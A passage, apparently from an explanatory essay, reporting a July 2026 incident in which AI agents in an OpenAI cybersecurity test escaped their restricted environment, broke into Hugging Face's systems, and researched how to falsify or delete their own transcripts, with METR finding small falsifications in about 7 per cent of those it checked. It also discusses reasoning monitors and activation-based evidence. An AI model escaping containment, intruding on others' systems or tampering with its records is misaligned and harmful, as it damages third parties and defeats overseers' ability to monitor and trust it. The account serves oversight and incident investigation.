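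In the most serious recent incident, in July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts how two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events from about 1,300 transcripts. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations, and the investigators could not run the model.

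OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the team could have been warned without inspecting the model's internal workings. But the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated and could not rule out more convincing ones that it had missed. Activations recorded outside the agents' reach would have been much harder to tamper with, but the tools for interpreting them invent details often enough that investigators would still have had to check any reading against the computer logs.
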